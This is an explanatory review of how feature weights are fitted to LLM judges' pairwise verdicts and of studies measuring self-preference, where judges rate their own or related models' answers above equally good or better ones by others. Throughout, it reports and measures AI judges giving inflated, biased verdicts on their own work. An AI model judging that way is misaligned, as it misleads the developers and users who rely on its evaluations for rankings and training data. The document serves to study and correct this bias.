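# Self-preference in LLM judges and its effect on feature weights fitted to their choices

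## How feature weights are fitted to an LLM judge's choices

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots and to produce preference data for training new ones, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. To find out what a judge favours, researchers measure features of the answers it compares, such as length, clarity or correctness, and estimate a weight for each feature from the judge's choices. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers by others, makes those weights harder to interpret. Since models differ in style, a preference for one model's answers can look like a preference for that model's style.

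### The verdicts

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of LLM judging: pointwise (judging one answer at a time), pairwise (choosing the better of two) and listwise (judging several answers together). Feature weights mostly come from pairwise verdicts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for pairwise judging. The prompt contains a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, while ignoring the answers' length and order. The model must write a short explanation, then answer A, B, or C for a tie.

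The instruction about order does not work very well. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These judges date from 2023, and the test is hard, since people sometimes cannot tell such answers apart either. But newer judges have the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 answer pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its verdict in 25.3% of cases, a small Qwen model in 44.4% and Llama3-8B-Instruct in 76.2%.

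Separating a judge's lean on content from its lean on position requires showing it the same two answers in both orders. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) write θ for the judge's lean towards answer A on its content and β for its lean towards whichever answer comes first. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B comes first. The first value alone is not enough to work out θ or β, but with both values, θ is a quarter of their sum and β is a quarter of their difference.

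Estimates of β vary widely between judges. On comparisons of summaries, Zhang and colleagues found about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (compatible with zero), −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Ignoring ties, this means that when Claude-Haiku-4.5 has no reason to prefer either summary's content, the odds are roughly 110 to 1 that it picks the second. Careful studies therefore show the judge every pair twice, once in each order.

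### The features

A feature is a measured property of an answer. A short script can count some features, such as words, headings and list items, and everyone who runs it gets the same number. Clarity and correctness need a reader, which in practice is usually another language model. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, gave a model a conversation, asked it whether the reply was, for instance, "easy to read and not too technical", and had it output only a number from 1 to 10.

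*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) divides features more finely. Structural features measure the text as a string, ignoring its meaning. Syntactic features depend on grammar, and semantic features depend on what the words mean. Semantic features come closest to what a reader cares about, but they also bring a second model's habits into the data, because a clarity score depends on the model that assigns it.

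### The logistic fit

The standard model is a logistic regression on differences between the two answers:

P(A preferred) = σ(b + w·Δx)

A is the answer shown first and B is the answer shown second. Δx is the list of feature differences, A's value minus B's, and w is the list of fitted weights, one per feature. The term w·Δx is the sum of each difference times its weight. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

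Under the model, each answer has a score, w·x, and the verdict depends on the gap between the two scores plus some noise. Subtracting the scores cancels anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the question. Software then searches for the values of b and w that make the recorded verdicts most probable, often with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

The intercept b is the judge's preference for one answer over the other when their measured features are identical. If every pair appears in both orders, b is the preference for first place (2β in the notation above). Some studies include a position term under another name. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which analyses choices between names and between numbers, includes "presented first" as a feature alongside properties such as starting with a vowel. *Interpretable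 Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) includes a position term to keep the judge's position preference out of the feature scores.

Word counts run into the hundreds and clarity ratings stop at 10, so their raw weights are not comparable. Researchers standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The mean cancels when one answer's value is subtracted from the other's, so only the division affects the weights. A standardised weight is the change in log-odds when the difference between A and B grows by one standard deviation and the other features are held fixed. Raising e to the power of the weight gives the factor by which the odds change.

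Take an invented judge with two features. In its candidate pool, the set of answers it compares together with the models that wrote them, length has a standard deviation of 120 words and rated clarity one of 1.5 points. The fit gives b = 0.3, a weight of 0.5 on length and a weight of 0.8 on clarity. Answer A has 420 words and a clarity of 6, answer B has 240 words and a clarity of 7.5. The difference in length is 180/120 = 1.5 standard deviations, and the difference in clarity is −1.5/1.5 = −1. The sum is

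0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.25

and σ(0.25) is 56%, so the model predicts a narrow win for the long answer. Now swap the order. The long answer loses the 0.3 it had for coming first and has 0.3 counted against it, its log-odds fall to −0.35, and its chance of winning drops to 41%. The features have not changed at all.

The same weight changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. One more standard deviation of clarity multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. That raises the long answer's probability of being chosen from 56% to 74%, but it would raise a probability of 95% only to 98%.

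A feature's standardised weight depends on how much the feature varies in the pool, so weights can differ between studies even if the judge behaves the same way in each. Suppose a judge adds 0.002 to the log-odds for each extra word. The standardised weight for length is 0.2 in a pool where length has a standard deviation of 100 words, and 0.5 in a pool where the standard deviation is 250 words.

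The fitted weights also depend on how the researcher handles pairs on which the two orders disagree. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting a win only when an answer wins in both orders and calling the rest ties. Dropping those ties before fitting the regression removes the close calls. Under the logistic model, if the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the log-odds among the remaining pairs are (b + w·Δx) + (−b + w·Δx) = 2w·Δx. The intercept cancels, as intended, but every weight doubles.

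### Where the method came from

Go and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to build a better preference model, not to describe LLM judges. A preference model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and its score is used to train a chatbot. The usual kind outputs a single score that nobody can inspect, and it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. In a compositional preference model, a language model rates 13 features of each answer, answer length is the fourteenth, and a logistic regression on the standardised differences between the two answers learns how to combine the features.

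The compositional preference model was fitted to 20,000 comparisons from each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF (replies by an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to posts on internet forums). To test it against a conventional preference model, each model picked the best of 16 generated answers, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the same batch. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's picks won 81.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 rated the features (in a single trial) and 74.2% when the smaller Flan-T5-XL rated them. The conventional model's picks won 58.8% of the time.

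So the fit was useful. Whether its weights describe anything stable is another matter, and the same work has a good test of that, because both raters scored the same HH-RLHF comparisons. These are some of the weights that Go and colleagues obtained, with a higher rating always meaning the more desirable end of the scale:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 ratings | Weight with Flan-T5-XL ratings |
|---|---|---|
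| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Both columns are fitted to the same people's choices, yet the weight on readability changes sign, while the weights on detail and factuality hardly change. Taken at face value, the left column means that people like readable answers (one standard deviation more readability raises the chance of winning an even match to 55%), and the right column means that they dislike them. This is probably partly because "readability" and "easy to understand" are nearly the same thing. Their weights almost cancel in the right column, so an answer that scores one standard deviation higher on both gains only 0.004.

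*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a similar design to study which features of an answer predict human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 24 features, and a Bayesian logistic regression predicted the human choices from those comparisons. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced the hand-picked features with 50 found by an automated procedure. Its largest positive weight on HH-RLHF, 0.283, was for "includes educational content".

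All of these weights describe human choices. Applying the method to an LLM judge only requires replacing the human verdicts with the judge's.

### What a weight licenses

Readers usually interpret a judge's fitted feature weights as its values. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses logistic regression to predict how much each feature changes an answer's win rate when the other features are held constant, and describes features as generally preferred if the predicted change is positive. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) fits regressions to four judges and finds that all of them except Skywork are biased towards long answers. It advises researchers to consider such differences when choosing a judge.

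A fitted weight is only predictive. Among pairs in this candidate pool that are alike on the other measured features, it gives the difference in the odds of winning associated with a difference in this one. A causal weight would give the change in the odds if someone edited only this feature of an answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the related caution that their weights describe a judge's "behavior, not its internal computation".

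An experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to measuring the causal effect of length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and pasted the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. A regression on ordinary answers might well still give GPT-4 a positive weight on length, because longer answers often contain more information. Both results would be correct, since only the experiment changes length while holding information constant.

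The two kinds of weight coincide only if the regression includes every confounder, meaning every variable that affects the judge's choice and also varies with the feature. The regression can partly separate the effects of measured features that overlap, though *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* warns that it may shift weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* checked for this and found mostly weak correlations, below 0.3, between its estimated effects, which it takes as a sign of sufficient data. This result is reassuring about the 24 features in the regression, but it doesn't show whether an unmeasured property is confounding their weights.

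Good performance also doesn't show which feature is responsible for it. When Go and colleagues cut their Flan-T5 version from fourteen features to six, its picks won 75.4% of comparisons instead of 74.2%, a difference well within the experiment's error.

The usual regression leaves out which model wrote each answer. Each model has its own style, such as long answers with headings or two plain paragraphs, and a judge may respond to who wrote an answer as well as to what is in it. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of this in 2023, when GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They drew no conclusion because they had little data and could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. If a judge favours its own answers and also writes the longest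 ones in the pool, a positive weight on length is equally consistent with a preference for long answers and a preference for its own, and a regression with no column for the author cannot distinguish the two.

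## How much judges favour their own answers once quality is controlled

The simplest measure of self-preference is a judge's win rate, meaning how often it picks its own answers over another model's. A high win rate doesn't prove bias, because a better model should prefer its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models judged their own solutions to 500 maths problems against those of seven other models. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, but in only 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Across the 11 judges, the win rate rose with the judge's own accuracy, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on three benchmarks.

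A fairer yardstick is the win rate that human raters give the same answers. By this yardstick, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour themselves in the 2023 experiments by Zheng and colleagues. But a judge can also depart from human raters because it judges badly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give the algebra. Suppose the judge's answer truly deserves to win on a share a of the questions. Let d be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to win, and u the same probability when it doesn't. The judge's win rate for itself is a·d + (1 − a)·u, and subtracting the true share a leaves

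gap = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − d)

Here (1 − a)·u is the undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and a·(1 − d) is the deserved credit it withholds. A judge that flips a coin has no preference, but its d and u are both 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 − a. It would seem to favour itself by 20 percentage points if its answers deserve to win 30% of the time, and to be biased against itself by the same amount if they deserve to win 70% of the time. A good measure of self-preference therefore has to allow for the quality of both the answers and the judging.

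### Holding human ratings fixed

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make self-preference a separate term in a regression. Their judges rate one answer at a time, and the model for a single rating is

judge's rating = α + δ + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η + ε

S is the score that human raters gave the same answer. The constant α applies to every rating, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is the slope that relates its ratings to the human ones (in the previous section, β stood for the lean towards a position). "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The term η accounts for differences between scoring dimensions such as helpfulness and conciseness, and ε is the residual.

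The coefficient γ, the own-text effect, is how many points higher the judge rates its own answer than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score. For example, if β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the judge gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a rating of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. If the human scores of the judge's own answers were on average about 0.31 points lower than those of the other answers, the judge's average ratings for the two groups would be equal, and someone comparing only those averages would miss the bias.

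Omitting the family term could also bias γ. The comparison group would then include other models from the judge's family, and if the judge favoured their answers too, γ would understate its preference for its own.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored each answer on six dimensions (completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness). The nine models then rated the same answers with the same rubric. Estimated γ was positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, which means that model rated its own answers lower than their human scores would predict. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models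 in their own families.

These effects are small in rating points. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to a difference of 0.02 between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Since average ratings mostly lie between 0.90 and 1.0, an effect of that size can still change a ranking. The effects also vary by dimension. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves more on logical correctness than on other dimensions. Llama 3 8B's negative effect was largest on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models.

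Judges rated longer answers higher, but the association nearly disappeared once the regression included the human score, and adding a length term for each judge barely changed γ. This matters because a judge that rewards long answers more than humans do, and also writes long answers, gets a positive γ without favouring itself. The same could happen with headings or tone, which this check did not cover.

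Noise in the human scores is a bigger worry. Suppose only a share r of the variation in human scores reflects true quality, and the judge's answers are truly better than the others by D. The regression then underestimates the slope, and its estimate of γ tends towards

γ + β·(1 − r)·D

where β is the slope on true quality. With invented values of β = 1, r = 0.5 and D = 0.04, a judge with no self-preference would show an effect of 0.02, which is about the size of the real estimates. The annotators did disagree a fair amount. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.28 where 1 is perfect, although all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time.

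This kind of error favours strong models and penalises weak ones, which roughly matches the signs of the effects found for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. It probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo also has a positive effect, although it is one of the older models in the set, and Llama 3 8B marks itself down most where humans see hardly any difference in quality. The estimates also stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with average ratings from a family of LLM judges and left that family's own answers and verdicts out of the regression.

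### Tasks with checkable answers

Human scores are unnecessary when a program can check which answer is right. Chen and colleagues used MATH500 (500 maths problems), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and MBPP+, a set of programming tasks with tests. The judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. The analysis below uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right, so each comparison has a correct verdict.

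The study calls self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is the right one and harmful when it is wrong. Plainer words are deserved and undeserved. The two measures have different denominators:

deserved share = picks of its own right answer / all picks of its own answer

undeserved rate = picks of its own wrong answer / all questions where the other answer was right

Some of the results, averaged over the seven opponents, are:

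| Judge | Deserved share (maths / knowledge / code) | Undeserved rate (maths / knowledge / code) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% / 33.3% / 53.4% | 32.7% / 30.1% / 44.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% / 69.1% / 86.8% | 63.6% / 46.9% / 39.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% / 88.8% / 81.0% | 34.3% / 73.4% / 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% / 84.1% / 85.1% | 86.2% / 73.5% / 62.7% |

When Qwen2.5-72B picks its own maths solution, that solution is nearly always right, but when its solution is wrong, it usually picks it anyway. Both can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose that on each of 100 questions only one of two answers is right, the judge's on 95 and its opponent's on 5. If the judge picks its own answer on 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5, then 93 of the 97 times it picks itself it is right, a deserved share of 96%. Its undeserved rate, how often it picks its own answer when that answer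 is wrong, is 80%.

The deserved share mostly reflects how good the model is at the task, so it can't show that a judge is fair. In this example, a judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would have a deserved share of 95%.

The undeserved rate has a different problem, which appears when the results are split by opponent. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a right one in 100% of cases when the opponent was Llama-3.2-1B, but in only 20.7% when it was GPT-4o. A general preference for its own text should have shown up against both. Plausibly, a tiny model sometimes guesses the right option but explains it poorly, and a judge that can't solve the question will reasonably pick the answer with the better explanation. The judge would then have made the same mistake whoever had written the wrong answer.

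### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues test whether a judge picks its own bad answers because they are its own or because the questions are hard. They take questions on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's, then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference on the same question. If difficulty is the only cause, the judge should pick the other model's bad answer about as often as its own, so they count only the excess picks of its own answer as self-preference.

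Write s(x, A, R) for the probability that the judge votes for answer A over the reference answer R on question x, averaged over both orders. The difference on one question is

Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, R) − s(x, stand-in's answer, R)

If several stand-ins qualify, the calculation averages over them. The test uses the paired t-statistic, mean(Δ) / √(Var(Δ)/N), where N is the number of examples. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero or negative.

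The study reruns four earlier experiments this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues. For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answers, a panel of LLMs decides which answer is worse. These are some of the results, in percentage points of vote probability:

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the stand-in | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 37.6 | 4.9 | 2,261 |
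| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (MATH500) | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Maths (MATH500) | 42.7 | 1.4 (not significant) | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own losing answers a 37.6% chance of winning and other models' losing answers about 32.7%, so only the 4.9-point difference is related to authorship. For Gemma-2-9B on the same task, more than half of the chance it gave its own losing answers remains after this subtraction.

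The full table has 54 combinations of judge and task. The excess is positive and significant at the 5% level in 28 of them, and zero or negative in 21. The average fall was 98.8% on MATH500, 82.6% on translation, 79.2% on AlpacaEval and 67.6% on truthfulness questions. A negative excess counts as a fall of more than 100%, so in these averages it can offset a large excess that remains in another judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still has an excess of 20 points on MATH500, though from only 20 examples. The paper also gives a headline figure of 89.6%, but it describes this figure in two incompatible ways and derives neither in the results section. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference that belongs to the comparisons that remain significant. In the introduction, it is the share that the judge's uncertainty explains.

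Self-preference can be compared with feature weights by converting it to log-odds. An increase from 32.7% to 37.6% adds about 0.22 to the log-odds, and Gemma-2-9B's increase from 20.6% to 43.5% adds about 1.1. These conversions are rough because they use average probabilities. The largest weight in Go and colleagues' table of human preferences was 0.42 per standard deviation. So even with quality controlled, authorship can matter as much as a substantial difference in a feature, at least for some judges.

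The excess grows with model size in the Qwen2.5 series. On MMLU it is 2.8 points for the 3B model, 10.3 for 7B, 12.9 for 14B, 17.1 for 32B and 19.3 for 72B. Larger models might favour themselves more, or their wrong answers might be more convincing than those of their stand-ins, since two answers both being wrong only loosely matches them for quality. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain ways of arguing, acquired in training, might explain the MMLU results.

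The paper reports several checks on the matching. The judges' win rates correlate at 0.85 with those of their stand-ins, so strong judges mostly get strong stand-ins. Results were consistent, but with larger errors, when the comparison used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer or only models of similar accuracy. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family changed little. These checks make a large mismatch in ability unlikely, but two equally wrong answers can still differ in style, and this design can't separate a judge's preference for its own style from a preference for its own text.

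Poor matching can also make a judge's self-preference look smaller than it is. GPT-4's stand-ins on the news summaries were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer models. GPT-4's excess of −22.8 points may only mean that the stand-ins wrote better summaries. It is therefore weak evidence against *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found self-preference on the same kind of task and linked its strength to self-recognition.

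Comparison with the stand-ins also casts doubt on a popular remedy, letting judges reason in writing before they answer. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, judges had to answer immediately. Allowing written reasoning first cut the undeserved rate on maths from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. When Roytburg and colleagues added written reasoning to their own test, Qwen2.5-7B's vote for its own wrong solutions barely fell, from 49.7% to 46.6%, while its excess doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points. Reasoning apparently helped it reject other models' wrong solutions more than its own. The number of examples also rose from 29 to 148 between the two runs, so the change can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Still, the result suggests that a fall in the undeserved rate may reflect better judging in general, without any reduction in self-preference.

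### Pairs of equal quality

Much of what people use LLM judges for has no right answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look instead for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no other role in the study, scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

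The measure is the share of equal-quality pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline. The baseline uses pairs that two other models wrote, and equals half the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that didn't favour its own answers would pick them in both orders this often.

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant effect. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, picking them in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, an effect of +30.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 was next at +22.6 points. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 favoured other models' answers most, picking its own in 19.3% of comparisons against a baseline of 42.2%, an effect of −22.9 points.

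Seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the two answers were at least 2.5 points apart, and four of those, including Llama-3.2-3B, did little better than chance. Llama-3.2-3B's measured self-preference is almost exactly zero, but it kept its verdict in only about 1.4% of the baseline pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so its choices depended almost entirely on position. Of the 13 competent judges, six favoured their own answers, five favoured others' and two did neither, so competence at judging doesn't determine the direction of the preference.

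The pairs labelled equal may still differ in quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is more than twice the threshold. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is decent agreement, since the test cases were chosen to be hard.

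Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general tastes in style. Its more serious weakness is that it averages over all the other models that wrote answers, so it can't remove a taste for one particular model's style. If every judge liked LongCat-Flash-Chat's answers more than the two scoring models did, LongCat-Flash-Chat would like them more too, and the formula would record this as self-preference. Similarly, if every judge liked Claude-Sonnet-4.5's answers less than the scoring models did, the formula would record a bias against its own answers. The votes of the other 19 judges on the same pairs would help show whether this happened. The study also doesn't separate self-preference from favour for related models.

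### Yes-or-no criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether asking the judge narrower questions removes self-preference. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. Two of their three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests that the code must pass.

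One measure of self-preference uses how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. It divides this error rate on the judge's own answers by the judge's average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A value of 1 means no self-preference, and 2 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

Judges showed a little bias even on IFEval, which tests easily checked instructions such as "no commas". Of the 12 judges, 11 had a ratio above 1, but the difference was significant for only two, Qwen3-235B (1.30) and Gemma-3-27B (1.08). On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

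GPT-5 had a high ratio, but it was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. When a judge makes few errors on other models' code, a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. The effect could also arise without favouritism. If GPT-5 fails a test because it misunderstood the problem, it may misunderstand the problem again when it grades the code. Pombal and colleagues report that the effect persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but neither control would remove a misunderstanding peculiar to one model. A fairer comparison would use another model's code with the same mistake.

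The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 48,562 criteria for medical conversations, many of them subjective. The study has no program to check them, so it treats the majority verdict of five large judges from different families as the truth. Six of the 12 judges had self-preference scores significantly above 1, with GPT-5 highest at 1.54, and four had scores significantly below 1, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71. GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points compared with the panel. Judges were more prone to self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

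The comparison between formats matters most for feature weights because they are usually fitted to pairwise verdicts. On IFEval, open-weight judges showed significantly more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when using a rubric or giving a direct score. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when another is next to it. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the effect but did not remove it.

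### The same judge under different tests

Several judges appear in more than one of these experiments, and few behave the same way in all of them. In the table, "points" means percentage points of vote probability for the stand-in test and share points for the equal-quality pairs. The ratios come from the rubrics.

| Judge | Favours its own answers | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths (+20.0 points), knowledge (+19.3) and code (+10.3), stand-in test | |
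| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge (+23.3 points) and code (+9.0), stand-in test | Maths (−3.8 points), stand-in test; AlpacaEval prompts (−15.1), equal-quality pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval prompts (+6.8 points), stand-in test | AlpacaEval prompts (−6.0 points), equal-quality pairs; maths (−4.7), stand-in test |
| Gemma-3-27B | AlpacaEval prompts (+15.2 points), equal-quality pairs; medical conversations (ratio 1.10) | Code (ratio 1.03, not significant) |
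| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code (ratio 1.78) | AlpacaEval prompts (−22.9 points), equal-quality pairs; medical conversations (ratio 0.93, not significant) |
| GPT-4 | Open-ended instructions, with human ratings as the control | News summaries (−17.8 and −22.8 points), stand-in test |

The entry for GPT-4 and human ratings comes from a smaller analysis by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. They applied their regression to existing crowdworker ratings and found a positive self-preference effect for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which agrees with what Zheng and colleagues saw in 2023.

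Llama-3.1-8B is the most awkward case because the sign of its self-preference changes between two experiments that both use AlpacaEval prompts. The experiments differ in their opponents and in what they hold fixed. The stand-in test measures whether the judge favours its own worse answers more than other models' worse answers, while the equal-quality test measures which of two similar answers it picks. A judge could favour its own worse answers in this way and still prefer other models' answers when quality is equal. Llama-3.1-8B also kept the same verdict after a swap in only about 16% of the baseline pairs, so its result there is based on a small share of its choices.

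The evidence for a positive effect is strongest for the larger Qwen2.5 models, which still show the effect on most of the checkable tasks even against another model's wrong answers. It is weakest for small models on maths, where the only positive effect remaining under the stand-in test for a judge below 32B is an uncertain 9.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B. For most other judges, the result depends on the task, the opponents and the control. A researcher who wants to remove self-preference from a judge's feature weights therefore can't take γ from a published table, and would have to estimate it on the same candidate pool as the weights.

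## Favour for related models and for model-written text in general

A judge may favour its own text. It may also favour answers by other models from its own developer, which is a family effect. All the judges in a study may also favour the same author, whether or not it is related to them. Telling these three patterns apart requires verdicts from several judges on the same authors.

### Reading a table of judges by authors

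The table below is invented. Oak and Elm are developers with two models each, and all four models act as both judges and authors. Each cell gives the percentage of trials in which the judge chose the author's text over a human's text on the same subject.

| Judge | Text by Oak 1 | Text by Oak 2 | Text by Elm 1 | Text by Elm 2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak 1 | 87 | 69 | 55 | 45 | 64 |
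| Oak 2 | 83 | 81 | 59 | 49 | 68 |
| Elm 1 | 71 | 61 | 63 | 45 | 60 |
| Elm 2 | 75 | 65 | 59 | 57 | 64 |
| Column mean | 79 | 69 | 59 | 49 | 64 |

In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each author, self-preference raises the values on the diagonal, where judge and author are the same model. Favour for related models raises the values in cells where two models from the same developer judge each other. An author that every judge rates highly has a high column mean.

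Reading along a row can hide a judge's preference for its own text when that text is unpopular with the other judges. Elm 2 chooses its own text 57% of the time, which is less often than it chooses Oak 1's (75%) but more often than the other three judges choose Elm 2's text (46% on average).

To correct for this, we can subtract the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then add the overall mean back once, because the two subtractions remove it twice. Oak 1's verdict on its own text becomes 87 − 64 − 79 + 64 = 8, and Elm 2's becomes 57 − 64 − 49 + 64 = 8. All four diagonal cells are 8, the four cells between models of one developer are 0, and the eight cells between developers are −4. The own-text effect is therefore 8 − (−4) = 12 percentage points, and the family effect is 0 − (−4) = 4 points. Comparing the diagonal with all the other cells would give only 10.7 points, because the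 family cells raise their average. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included a family term in their regression for the same reason.

The subtraction doesn't show why a column is high. Oak 1 may write better texts, or the four judges may share a taste that people don't have. Deciding between these explanations requires human choices on the same texts.

### Models and people choosing between the same texts

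*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compares human-written and model-written versions of product descriptions and scientific abstracts. For the products, GPT-4 reduced a human's description to a list of facts, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For the papers, a model wrote an abstract from the full text and was told to match the human abstract's length. A judge saw the two versions in both orders and had to choose which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review, without being asked about the writing.

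The first version of the study used model-written text only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2025 version in the journal *PNAS* added film summaries and used five models both to write texts and to judge them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. It covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, and GPT-3.5's in 55% to 76%. Human choosers picked GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%.

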